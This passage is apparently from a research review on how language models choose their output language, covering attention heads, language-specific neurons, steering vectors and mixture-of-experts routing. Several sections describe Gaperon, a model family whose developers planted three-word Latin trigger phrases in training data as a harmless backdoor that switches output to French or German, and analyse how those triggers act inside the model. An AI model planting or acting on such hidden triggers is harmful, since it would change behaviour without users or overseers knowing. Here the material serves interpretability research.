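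Kim and Lee tried to measure the influence of Chinese training data more directly. They assigned every vocabulary token to the language whose probe direction it matched best, then calculated what share of the tokens assigned to Chinese were actually Chinese. The share was 16.43% in three models based on Qwen2.5 and 3.90% in two English-centred ones. They attribute the difference to the training data but report no correction for the number of Chinese tokens in each vocabulary. A vocabulary with four times as many Chinese tokens could produce a similar ratio even if tokens were assigned at random.

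Patching gives firmer evidence, though only for Qwen 1.5 7B. Like Llama 2, it translated a concept more easily when the concept's representation was averaged over several languages than when it came from one. This suggests that a model trained on much more Chinese than Llama 2 also shares concepts across languages, but it does not show whether those concepts lie closer to Chinese or to English.

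## The signals that settle the output language

Many requests contain several signals about which language to answer in, and these can conflict. The model has to choose one language before it produces the first word. Researchers study this choice by creating conflicts between languages, either in the prompt or inside the model, and checking which components change the language of the answer.

### Cues that can disagree

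A model can take the output language from at least six kinds of cue:

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Language of the question | 天空为什么是蓝色的？ |
| Explicit instruction | A request to answer in Chinese |
| System prompt | A standing rule that every answer must be in French |
| Examples | Several English sentences, each followed by a Chinese translation |
| Earlier turns | A conversation in German before a question in English |
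| Words already written | An answer that begins with "Le ciel" |

Cross-lingual tests of language confusion ask a question in one language and explicitly instruct the model to answer in another. In the English prompts with embedded Korean, the conflict is between two languages within the question.

Gaperon is a model family trained on a large amount of French text. Its developers planted two triggers in the training text, each a fixed sequence of three Latin words. One trigger overrides the language of an English passage and makes the model continue in French, and the other makes it continue in German. The triggers are a harmless version of a backdoor, a hidden phrase that an attacker plants in training data to set off unwanted behaviour later.

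Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, added the three-word French trigger to the end of English passages. The 8-billion-parameter version of the model switched to French 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, French scored higher than English on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

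The switch therefore depends on these particular words, not just on Latin-looking text. A human reader would not recognise them as a request for French, but the model learned to treat them as a cue because French text followed them in training.

### Heads that carry the output language

Only attention heads can bring a cue to the prompt's last position, so Lasnier and colleagues tested the heads one by one in the 1, 8 and 24 billion parameter versions of Gaperon. They split 1,000 English passages into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To test for French, they used a French context as the clean input and the English context as the corrupted input. For both inputs, they scored $y$, the first token of the French continuation.

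They then ran the model on the corrupted input $\tilde x$ and replaced the output $a_i$ of a single head with $\bar a_i$, the head's average output over all the French contexts. The head's score is again the change in the log probability of the correct first token:

$$\Delta_i=\log p(y\mid \tilde x,\ a_i\leftarrow\bar a_i)-\log p(y\mid\tilde x).$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one passage, such as its topic, so a high score points to something French contexts share.

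At most ten heads stood out in each model, and many of them were the same for all four languages. Lasnier and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the ratio of shared items to all distinct items that Anthropic also used for features. If two lists of ten heads have $X$ in common, they contain $20-X$ distinct heads, so

$$J=\frac{X}{20-X}.$$

In the 8B model, the index for pairs of languages ranged from 0.33 to 0.67, which means that each pair shared five to eight of their ten heads. Two random lists of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. French shared fewer heads with the other languages, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the training data.

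Languages share these heads, but the heads' outputs differ by language. Lasnier and colleagues examined one prominent head in each model and found that its average outputs for French and German pointed in largely unrelated directions. Such a head is better understood as able to signal several languages than as specific to one.

Other models show signs of similar sharing. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) found that one head in layer 29 of Gemma-2-9B contributed more than any other head to the features of all four languages tested. This evidence is correlational because the study compared the head's output with the features without changing either. *Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found both language-specific and language-general heads in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, so the degree of sharing may vary.

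To further test what the heads do, Lasnier and colleagues compared English passages followed by a real trigger with the same passages followed by fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens. They ranked the heads again and compared the top ten with the top ten for ordinary text in the same language. Across model sizes and languages, the Jaccard index was between 0.18 and 0.43, which means the two lists shared three to six heads. Even five shared heads would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

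The head they examined in each model also produced similar outputs after a French trigger and after ordinary French text, and likewise for German. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six comparisons, but 0.13 for French in the smallest model. The trigger thus appears to switch the language largely through components that the model also uses for ordinary French and German text. Switching off the shared heads made both ordinary German text and German text after the trigger harder to predict.

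This experiment covered only languages written in the Latin script, so it did not test Chinese. Findings about heads also do not always carry over from one model to another. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* repeated an experiment on how GPT-2 handles conflicting facts, and found that heads in the larger Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. This is a reason to look for language heads in several model families, although the repeated experiment did not study language choice.

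### Separating the language from the meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, did so with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They studied translation between English and ten other languages, including Chinese, in both directions. A translation has to be in the right language and to preserve the meaning of the original, and they looked for the heads behind each requirement separately. Their prompts gave five examples and a new sentence to translate, without any instruction. They corrupted the examples in two ways:

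| Prompt | Sentences paired with the English originals | What the examples no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct French translations | |
| Language corruption | Correct translations into a mixture of other languages | Which language to write in |
| Meaning corruption | Unrelated French sentences | That the answer should mean the same |

For each corruption, they patched in a head's average output from clean prompts, as in the Gaperon experiment. Because a translated sentence has many tokens, they had to decide which one to score. They chose the position $i^*$ at which the clean prompt $c$ and the corrupted prompt $\tilde c$ lead to the most different predictions after the same partial translation $y_{<i}$:

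$$i^*=\arg\max_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid c,y_{<i})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\tilde c,y_{<i})\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In Gemma-3-4B, scoring the first token of the translation identified the same top two language heads, which supports the simpler measure used for Gaperon.

Only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, stood out for either requirement. The researchers call those that respond to the first corruption "language heads" and those that respond to the second "translation heads". The two groups overlap little. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for each role shared less than a quarter of their members (a Jaccard index of 0.13).

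Language heads and translation heads also contribute different information. When the researchers converted the average output of the top language head in Gemma-3-4B into vocabulary tokens, translation into French gave tokens such as "French", "Québec" and "France", and translation into Chinese gave common Chinese words such as 其他 ("other") and 可以 ("can"). The top translation head gave a mix of tokens from many scripts, which was much the same for different target languages. Its outputs for one pair of languages also largely worked for another, except with Wolof, which the models write poorly.

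To test whether the heads are necessary, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues replaced the examples with an instruction that named both languages, and set the heads' outputs to zero. Without 1% of its language heads, Gemma-3-12B could no longer translate from English into the requested language and often mixed several languages in one sentence. Without translation heads, it tended to repeat the original text or translate it badly. When the target was English, the model still wrote English in both cases, but the translations got worse.

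The search for language heads used only examples, while this test used only an instruction, so the same heads matter for both cues. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group made the model translate a sentence given without examples or an instruction about as well as it did when instructed. Adding only one group's outputs gave much worse results.

Earlier work on Llama-2-7B gives some independent support. In a study of single-word translation from English to Chinese, four of the five most important heads were also language heads by the new method. The most important head, however, had almost no effect on whole sentences, so the set of heads depends partly on the task. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* finds a similar division by studying neurons, with one process maintaining the target language and another representing the meaning.

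### Changing the language of a word that comes from an image

In translation, the meaning always comes from text in some language, but a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can get the meaning from a picture. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of coloured shapes and asked in English, German, French or Chinese for the name of one shape. Without any intervention, the model always named the right shape in the language of the question.

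The researchers then patched heads between runs that differed in both language and image. Suppose one run has a Chinese question about a star and the other has a French question about a circle, which normally produces *cercle*. If a patch from the Chinese run into the French one transfers only the language, the answer becomes the Chinese word for "circle". Neither run produces that word without the patch, so the patch cannot have copied the answer from the Chinese run.

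They ranked all 1,152 heads on one set of images, took the top 16, and tested them on new images. A second task used drawings of 16 kinds of object instead of shapes.

| Heads patched | Coloured shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 16 language heads, for every token of the answer | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| 16 language heads, for the first token only | 90.7% | 78.4% |
| Random heads | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that named the right thing in the new language. The search on objects selected 10 of the same 16 heads, including the two strongest.

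After the first token, the unpatched heads once again carry the language of the question, but most answers continue in the new language. The words already written can therefore outweigh the question as a cue to the output language. However, the answers are very short, and there is often only one sensible way to finish a half-written French word. A long answer would have more opportunities to switch back.

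Other heads determine which thing the model names, and these differ between shapes and objects. Patching 32 heads that collect information from the relevant part of the image changed the shape named in 82.0% of cases and never changed the language. Patching the same heads changed the object named in only 9.8% of cases, but a new search found 32 heads that changed it in 86.1% of cases, again without changing the language.

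Gandikota and colleagues also tested whether one fixed vector could replace the patches. They added up what the 16 heads write to the residual stream, averaged the sum over many runs in a language $L$, and subtracted the same average for English:

$$v_L=\mathbb E_L\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{16}o_i\Big]-\mathbb E_{\text{English}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{16}o_i\Big],\qquad h'_{24}=h_{24}+v_L.$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of head $i$, and $h_{24}$ is the residual stream at layer 24. The vector contains nothing from the run that it changes. They added it to runs with an English question, including text-only prompts about things that appeared in none of the images:

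| Vector from | Prompt | French | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | New images | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Coloured shapes | Text only | 65% | 100% | 60% |
| Objects | New images | 15% | 100% | 36% |
| Objects | Text only | 0% | 100% | 7% |

A single vector is enough to make Qwen answer in Chinese regardless of the content, but for French and German this works mainly on the shapes task. Nearly every edit was less effective on the object-naming task because object names are often several tokens long. Subtracting the French or German vector from a run in that language always restored English. Returning the model to English is therefore easier than moving it reliably to another European language, which is consistent with English being its default. The ease of switching to Chinese suggests that Chinese also has a strong position in Qwen.

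### From cue to answer, step by step

The first step is detection, in which early layers register a cue and heads bring the result to the last position of the prompt. The Gaperon trigger gives the most detailed view of it. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise, restored the original activations at one place at a time, and measured how much of the switch to French came back:

$$\text{recovery}=100\times\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

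$D$ is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English tokens. Its median was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. At these values, a patch with 50% recovery raises $D$ to 2.3.

Restoring the last position had little effect in the first layers and nearly the full effect after layer 7, so the signal reaches that position mainly in layers 3 to 7 of 32. No single attention head in those layers recovered more than about 3%, and the top ten together recovered 20–25%. The start of this range is less certain than the end. When the researchers replaced the trigger with common English words instead of noise, restoring layer 3 recovered 47%, compared with 1% with noise, while the results from layer 7 onward hardly changed.

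For ordinary questions, there is causal evidence that the language signal reaches the last prompt token in the early layers, but not of how it gets there. Gandikota and colleagues switched off the 16 language heads in Qwen3-VL during a Chinese run and copied in the last prompt token's state from the same question in English. Copying the state at layer 4 of 36 or later moved the prediction most of the way to the English word. This result is consistent with the edit of Claude's early language features, which also changed the language of the answer. The claim that particular early heads collect the signal from the question's characters is an inference from the trigger and the architecture.

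There is less evidence on how a model chooses a language when cues conflict. In translation, examples and instructions depend on the same language heads, and Gaperon's triggers act through many of the heads that ordinary text uses. Conflicting cues therefore plausibly compete for influence over a small set of shared heads. But the translation experiments never paired an instruction with conflicting examples, and in the image tasks the language of the question was the only cue in the prompt. A direct test would patch these heads when cues conflict, such as when a system prompt requires French but the user writes in Chinese.

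The signal then travels through the layers to the point where the model forms a word. In Gaperon, replacing the state of the last position at any single layer removed about 95% or more of the trigger's effect. This is inevitable at the final layer, because the next token depends only on that position. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where the trigger's words are still present at earlier positions but later attention heads do not restore the signal.

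Probes trained on ordinary French and English nevertheless classified the triggered state as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is at right angles to the normal direction for French, but they also found that the normal direction is poorly defined in those layers, so this is uncertain. The patches are stronger evidence, and they show that a signal for French can be present even when a probe classifies the state as English.

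Chinese questions have a more robust route in Qwen3-VL. Gandikota and colleagues removed parts of the language signal and counted how many answers changed to English:

| Change to the model | German question | French question | Chinese question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 language heads switched off | 99.6% | 88.4% | 0% |
| 16 language heads and 64 further heads switched off | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Last prompt token at layer 8 set to its English average | 0% | 0% | 0% |
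| Both the layer-8 change and the 16 heads switched off | 100% | 100% | 89% |

The additional heads come from a separate search for each language. Switching off the 64 heads for Chinese while leaving the 16 language heads on produced no answers in English.

For Chinese, either the early state of the last token or the 16 heads can preserve the output language. The layer-8 change replaces the language signal at the last position with an English one, but the answer stays in the language of the question as long as the 16 heads work. The heads must therefore get the language from earlier positions. Setting them to their English average, instead of switching them off, turned every Chinese answer into English, so an active English signal can override the early state of the last token.

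In the last step, late feed-forward layers combine the language with the content. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the 16 heads but held the last three feed-forward steps at their original values, the language changed in only 0.9% of cases for shapes and 5.0% for objects. Holding the other attention heads in the same layers made little difference. In Gaperon, too, the last feed-forward step made the largest single contribution to the switch, with a recovery of about 62%.

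Another experiment suggests that these layers can translate content they receive from elsewhere. The researchers took the vocabulary direction of an English noun unrelated to the image and added it at layer 26 of a German, French or Chinese run. On the shape task, the model produced the noun in the language of the question in 74.6% of cases and in English in 4.6%. When they added the same direction later, after the language heads had acted, the model produced the English noun in 69.2% of cases and the translation in 3.8%.

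Srivastav steered models along a language axis and found that the most effective layer depends on the model, the pair of languages and the direction of the change. But training results also point to the late layers. *LinguaMap* reports that fine-tuning only the final layers of Qwen-3-32B and Bloom-7.1B, 3–5% of their parameters, kept over 98% of answers in the right language across six languages. Fine-tuning the whole model did about equally well.

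## Neurons and experts that specialise in a language

Some neurons in the late feed-forward layers, which turn a language signal into words, are active mostly on text in one language. In 2024, two research groups found that changing a small number of these neurons could change the language a model writes in. It is less clear whether the neurons determine the output language or only help produce text in it. A similar question applies on a larger scale to mixture-of-experts models, which send text in different languages to partly different sub-networks.

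### An entropy score for neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, score each neuron by how unevenly it responds to different languages. They run text in one language at a time through a model and count how often neuron $j$ in layer $i$ has an activation above zero. This gives an activation probability $p^k_{i,j}$ for each language $k$. They divide the probabilities by their sum and compute the entropy of the resulting shares:

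$$\tilde p^{\,k}_{i,j}=\frac{p^k_{i,j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{l}p^m_{i,j}},\qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_{i,j}=-\sum_{k=1}^{l}\tilde p^{\,k}_{i,j}\log\tilde p^{\,k}_{i,j}.$$

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. A low score means that the neuron is active mainly on one or two languages. The study covered seven languages, and three invented neurons show how the score behaves:

| Neuron | Active on Chinese tokens | Active on tokens in each of six other languages | Score |
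|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 0.38 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 1.95 |
| C | 0.1% | 0% | 0 |

For neuron A, the seven probabilities add up to 0.86, so Chinese has a share of 0.93 and each of the other six languages has a share of 0.0116. Its score is the entropy of these shares, $0.93\times0.072+6\times0.0116\times4.45=0.38$. Neuron B has seven equal shares and therefore the highest possible score, $\log 7=1.95$. Neuron C has the lowest possible score, although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, and exclude neurons like C by also requiring a high activation probability in at least one language. The threshold for that probability was 0.515 in the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters.

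The method selects a fixed percentage of neurons, so it returns a set even when no neuron in the model is very specific to one language. The score also depends on which languages are compared. A neuron that looks specific to Spanish might respond just as strongly to Portuguese, which was not among the seven languages tested. And since each text is in a single language, the score can't distinguish a neuron that responds to reading Chinese from one that helps the model write it.

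The method selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the largest Llama 2. Only 836 were specific to English, compared with 5,153 for Chinese and about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. This fits the later finding by Harrasse and colleagues that the dominant language has fewer frequently active features. The selected neurons were concentrated at the two ends of the model. About 7,000 were in the second layer and more than 1,000 were in each of the last four layers, compared with only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47.

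### What switching neurons did in 2024

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and asked Llama 2 open-ended questions in several languages. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random neurons | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
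| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

Disabling a language's neurons hurt answers in that language most, but it also hurt answers in similar languages. Without the French neurons, the score for Spanish answers fell from 3.51 to 2.29. Chinese and Japanese had about a quarter of their neurons in common, which the researchers attribute to the languages' shared characters.

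In one example, the researchers asked in Simplified Chinese how it feels to stand on the summit of Mount Everest. When they turned off the Simplified Chinese neurons, the model answered in a mix of English and Chinese sentences, with the Chinese in Traditional characters. The model could still write Chinese, so the neurons may support a particular written form more than the language itself. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) tests this possibility for language-associated units in general and, as its title indicates, finds that script matters more than linguistic structure.

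Switching neurons on had a clearer effect on the choice of language. Llama 2 often answered in English when asked a question in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised a language's neurons to their average activation on text in that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 87% to 99% for Chinese and from 40% to 99% for Indonesian. The quality of the answers improved slightly in every language except Vietnamese. With Spanish neurons off and Chinese neurons on, the model answered a Spanish question about time management in fluent Chinese, except for the first word, the English "Time".

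Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, found these neurons differently. They averaged each neuron's activation over a text and measured how well this average predicted whether the text was in the target language. They then took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons. The lowest-scoring neurons are also informative because their activation tends to be lower in the target language than in others.

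To test these neurons, Kojima and colleagues fixed them at their median value for the target language and let the models write 100 texts from nothing but a start-of-text token. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over six languages:

| Model | No change | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 564 million parameters | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
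| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

For Chinese in BLOOM, the top neurons alone had no useful effect, but the bottom neurons alone raised the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 89%. The entropy score would miss many neurons of this kind, because a neuron that is equally active on six languages and inactive on Chinese scores $\log 6=1.79$, close to the maximum, even though its inactivity identifies Chinese perfectly.

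Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, was much harder to steer than the two multilingual models, but steering did work when the prompt supplied some content. Kojima and colleagues asked it to translate an English sentence about Machu Picchu into "a target language". The unmodified model repeated the English sentence. With the neurons for German, French, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese fixed, it translated the sentence into that language, although the Chinese version got the name of Machu Picchu wrong. The prompt contained no cue to any of these languages, so the choice of language must have come from the fixed neurons.

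### Newer models and related languages

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied the entropy score to four newer models and 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the selected neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with few in the first half. Their number also peaked in the later layers of Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya Expanse. The large early group in Llama 2 is therefore not a general property of language models. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from architecture or training data, and note that BLOOM, an older but more multilingual model, also had most of its language-specific neurons in late layers.

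Related languages share many of these neurons. In Llama-3.1, Swedish and Danish had 290 in common, at least two thirds of each language's set. Languages with their own scripts had more neurons of their own and shared few with languages written in the Latin script. With the 1% cut-off, the method found 61 neurons for English, 269 for French, 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan. A model can have many neurons for a language and still be poor at it. On a four-choice reading test, Llama-3.1 scored 85% in English but only 32% in Tibetan, not far above chance.

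How much sharing researchers find also depends on their method. Kojima and colleagues found an overlap of less than 5% for every pair of languages they compared. In their smallest XGLM model, Chinese and Japanese shared only 27 of 2,000 neurons, far less than the quarter that Tang and colleagues found in Llama 2. The two studies used different models, but they also scored neurons differently. Kojima and colleagues give a neuron a lower score for one language if it also responds to any other, so a neuron active on both Chinese and Japanese scores lower for each. With the entropy score that Tang and colleagues use, a neuron active on two languages can still qualify.

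Gurgurov and colleagues then tried to make Llama-3.1 answer in a language that the prompt did not ask for. They translated six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", into all 21 languages. For each question, they multiplied the activations of the input language's neurons by zero and added to each target-language neuron its average activation $b_i$:

$$a_i \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ (input language)},\qquad a_i \leftarrow a_i+b_i \ \text{ (target language)}.$$

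With the largest set of neurons, 55% of the answers were in the target language. Activating the target neurons without switching off the others gave 43%, as did replacing the target activations with fixed averages instead of adding to them. It was easier to make the model answer in well-represented languages such as Chinese, Korean and German than in languages with less training data. These rates are for a base model answering very short questions, and they don't measure fluency.

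### Which language appears when English is suppressed

If a model favours English, suppressing its English neurons should reveal the next language in line. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 70 questions in English and suppressed the neurons of one major language after another:

| Languages suppressed | Languages that appeared |
|---|---|
| English | Some Spanish, French and Russian |
| English and French | Mainly Russian, some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
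| The above plus Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| The above plus German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers were still in English, Spanish or French after those languages were suppressed. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, but the order of languages was somewhat different.

Setting the English neurons to zero did not produce the effect. The researchers had to set them to −1 in Llama-3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. Zero removes a neuron's contribution, while a negative value reverses it. The experiment therefore shows what the models write when pushed away from English, rather than when their English neurons are missing, which makes the table harder to read as a ranking of the models' preferences.

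The other complication is that related languages share neurons. Suppressing French also suppresses some of the neurons the model uses for Spanish and Italian, which may help explain why Russian appears next. A language could rank high because it shares few neurons with those already suppressed. This may have raised Chinese's rank in the last two rows, since Chinese has many neurons of its own.

### Shifting the default language to Hindi or Spanish

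In *Neural FOXP2*, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to change LLaMA-3 8B's default language, so that it would begin in Hindi or Spanish when the prompt gives only weak cues about which language to use. They call the units they edit "language neurons", but these are features from a learned dictionary, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They prefer these features to individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to language, topic and style at once.

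They measure the default by the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens, averaged over the first three tokens of the answer:

$$\Delta M=\frac13\sum_{t=1}^{3}\Big(\sum_{u\in V_{\text{Hindi}}}p(u\mid \text{text before } t)-\sum_{u\in V_{\text{English}}}p(u\mid \text{text before } t)\Big).$$

If Hindi tokens have a total probability of 0.15 and English tokens 0.70, $\Delta M$ is −0.55. The measure covers only the start of the answer because later tokens mostly continue the language already in use.

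A feature qualifies if it is more active on Hindi prompts than on English prompts with the same meaning, and if a small increase in its activation raises $\Delta M$. The edit adds the average difference between Hindi and English to the selected features and subtracts the part of their activation that is typical of English. Saha and colleagues apply it in a band of early to middle layers, and compare it with several alternatives:

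| Change | $\Delta M$ for Hindi | Language identifier's score for Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | 0.12 |
| Instruction to answer in Hindi | −0.23 | 0.36 |
| Same edit on random features | −0.49 | 0.16 |
| Same edit outside the chosen layers | −0.34 | 0.28 |
| Full edit | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The results for Spanish were similar. The Hindi edit raised the Spanish measure by only 0.03, so editing did more than push the model away from English. However, the instruction worked surprisingly poorly, which makes the edit look better by comparison.

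Saha and colleagues distinguish a model's default language from its proficiency in that language. Their edit changed which language the model started in without making it better at the tasks. Although they describe the edit as improving Hindi and Spanish on translation, question answering and other tasks, the overall task score in their comparison changed by −0.01.

### The search for a single controlling neuron

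If a few hundred neurons can change the output language, a single one of them might be decisive. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, while repeating Anthropic's antonym experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used 54 prompts, asking for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in each of nine languages.

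For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the scores of the most likely next tokens. To do this, they replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of those scores. They then tested whether a neuron's contribution could identify the language of the prompt. For Chinese, for example, they measured the probability that a neuron contributes more on a random Chinese prompt than on a random prompt in another language. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and values near 1 or 0 mean that the contribution separates Chinese prompts from the rest.

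Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language, compared with tens for the word or for the property it describes, such as temperature. The language neurons appeared at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers, which partly agrees with Gurgurov and colleagues' findings in the model's base version. Some neurons were very influential. One in the last layer contributed 24% on average on Hindi prompts and nothing on the others, while the strongest Chinese neuron contributed 3%.

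Arora and colleagues found no neuron that controls the output language by itself. They suggest that many of the neurons handle narrower tasks, such as producing a particular part of speech in one language. In a different task, the researchers changed one neuron's activation and made the same model name a state instead of its capital on most of their test questions. Control of the output language is apparently more distributed. However, the antonym prompts were always in the language of the answer, so some of the neurons may encode the input language.

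### Choosing a language or helping to write it

Neurons that are active on Chinese text could help the model choose Chinese, or they could help it form Chinese words once it has chosen. Researchers can test for these roles by switching the neurons off. The model should then answer fluently in another language, such as English, if the neurons help choose the language, but if they only help write it, the model should still try to write Chinese and do it badly.

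Most of the results for switching neurons off fit the second role. Llama 2's Chinese answers became worse and mixed several written forms. Tang and colleagues also found that removing a language's neurons made the model worse at predicting text in that language. The preceding text in that test already determines the language, so the removal must have largely damaged the model's ability to continue the text.

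The results for switching neurons on are compatible with the second role as well as with choice. Suppose that the best English word scores 5 and the best Chinese word 3, and that ten neurons, active whenever the model writes Chinese, each add 0.3 to the scores of Chinese words. Forcing all ten on raises the best Chinese word to 6, so the model picks it over the English word. That word then makes the next word more likely to be Chinese, which helps keep the whole answer in Chinese. In normal use, though, those neurons might become active only after an earlier signal has set the language to Chinese.

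Experiments on attention heads support this order of events for the late layers. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the language heads in Qwen3-VL but held the last feed-forward steps fixed, the output language almost never changed, so the late neurons carry out a change that begins in the heads. Setting the English neurons of Llama-3.1 to zero did not stop it from answering in English, which also fits this order. But English is the model's default, and it may not need active neurons to select it.

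Some neurons may be more directly involved in choosing the language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) divides single-language neurons into a positive-region and a negative-region group, and tests which can steer the output. The positive group for English and the neurons chosen by the entropy score both switched the output to English almost perfectly. For other target languages, only the negative group worked. The paper concludes that the positive group produces English and the negative group switches the model away from an English context. This resembles the BLOOM result, in which the neurons with lower activation on Chinese caused the Chinese output.

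How much more active a neuron is in one language than in others is a poor guide to its function. *CRANE* (2026) therefore selects neurons by their relevance to the output instead, and tests them by intervention. It finds that neurons contribute disproportionately to particular languages but still help process others. Neural FOXP2 likewise requires that a feature change the first few tokens, which brings it closer to measuring language choice. However, its edit combines many features and does not establish that the unmodified model uses them to choose the language it answers in.

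A more direct test would use a prompt that asks for an answer in a different language, such as an English question with an instruction to answer in Chinese. Researchers could switch off the Chinese neurons only at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any Chinese. A fluent English answer would show that these neurons contribute to the choice of language, while a Chinese answer would mean that the signal reaches the output by another route. For now, the evidence mostly supports the view that attention heads carry the language signal and late neurons turn it into words, though some earlier or negatively responding units may also contribute to the choice.

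### How experts divide up languages

Mixture-of-experts models divide the work at a coarser level. For each token, a layer adds up the weighted outputs of the $K$ experts that its router scores highest:

$$y=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }K}g_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(h).$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is the feed-forward network of expert $e$, and the weights $g_e$ come from the router's scores $z_e$. The router chooses experts for each token separately, so a single sentence can use many experts. During training, developers usually penalise uneven use of the experts so that the router doesn't send all the tokens to a few of them.

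Bandarkar and colleagues examined four such models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. They ran English sentences and their translations into 12 languages through each model. For every sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens, which gives a profile $q$ of how much the sentence relies on each expert. They then compared the English and translated profiles:

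$$\mathrm{Div}(L,\ell)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(q_i^{\text{English},\ell},\,q_i^{L,\ell}\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. $D$ is a version of it adjusted for how concentrated the router's choices are in each layer. $D$ is 0 when a sentence and its translation use the experts in the same proportions.

The divergence was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle layers. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. OLMoE, trained on English, showed it for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. Languages thus share the most in the middle layers, as they do in ordinary transformers.

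The models also did better in languages whose middle-layer expert selection resembled that for English. Bandarkar and colleagues compared each language's divergence from English with the models' accuracy on a reading test about the same passages. The correlation was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and weaker in GPT-OSS, between −0.40 and −0.60. Bambara, a West African language in which the models scored close to chance, had a high divergence throughout.

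Such a correlation could arise because languages with more training data have both better accuracy and more similar routing. Similar languages also use similar experts, although Bandarkar and colleagues found this explains only a small part of the pattern. They therefore changed which experts the model selected to see whether accuracy would also change.

### Using the experts for English mathematics in other languages

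The intervention starts by finding the experts that specialise in a task. For mathematics, Bandarkar and colleagues measured how often the router selected each expert on English mathematics problems and on general English text, and subtracted the second figure from the first. An expert that receives 45% of the tokens in mathematics problems and 10% in general text has a difference of 0.35, so it counts as a mathematics expert at a threshold of 0.3. At this threshold, none of the mathematics or medicine experts also specialised in languages other than English.

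While a model solved problems in other languages, the researchers raised the router's scores for the mathematics experts in the middle layers. In Qwen3, they did this for 22 experts in layers 8 to 35 of 48:

$$z_e'=z_e+0.5\,s(z),$$

where $s(z)$ is the standard deviation of the router's scores for that token. If the standard deviation is 2, for instance, each chosen expert gains 1 point and becomes more likely to be among the top $K$. In GPT-OSS, they forced the selection instead, by setting the scores of the chosen experts to the maximum.

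| Model | Average accuracy in ten other languages, before | After | Chinese, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
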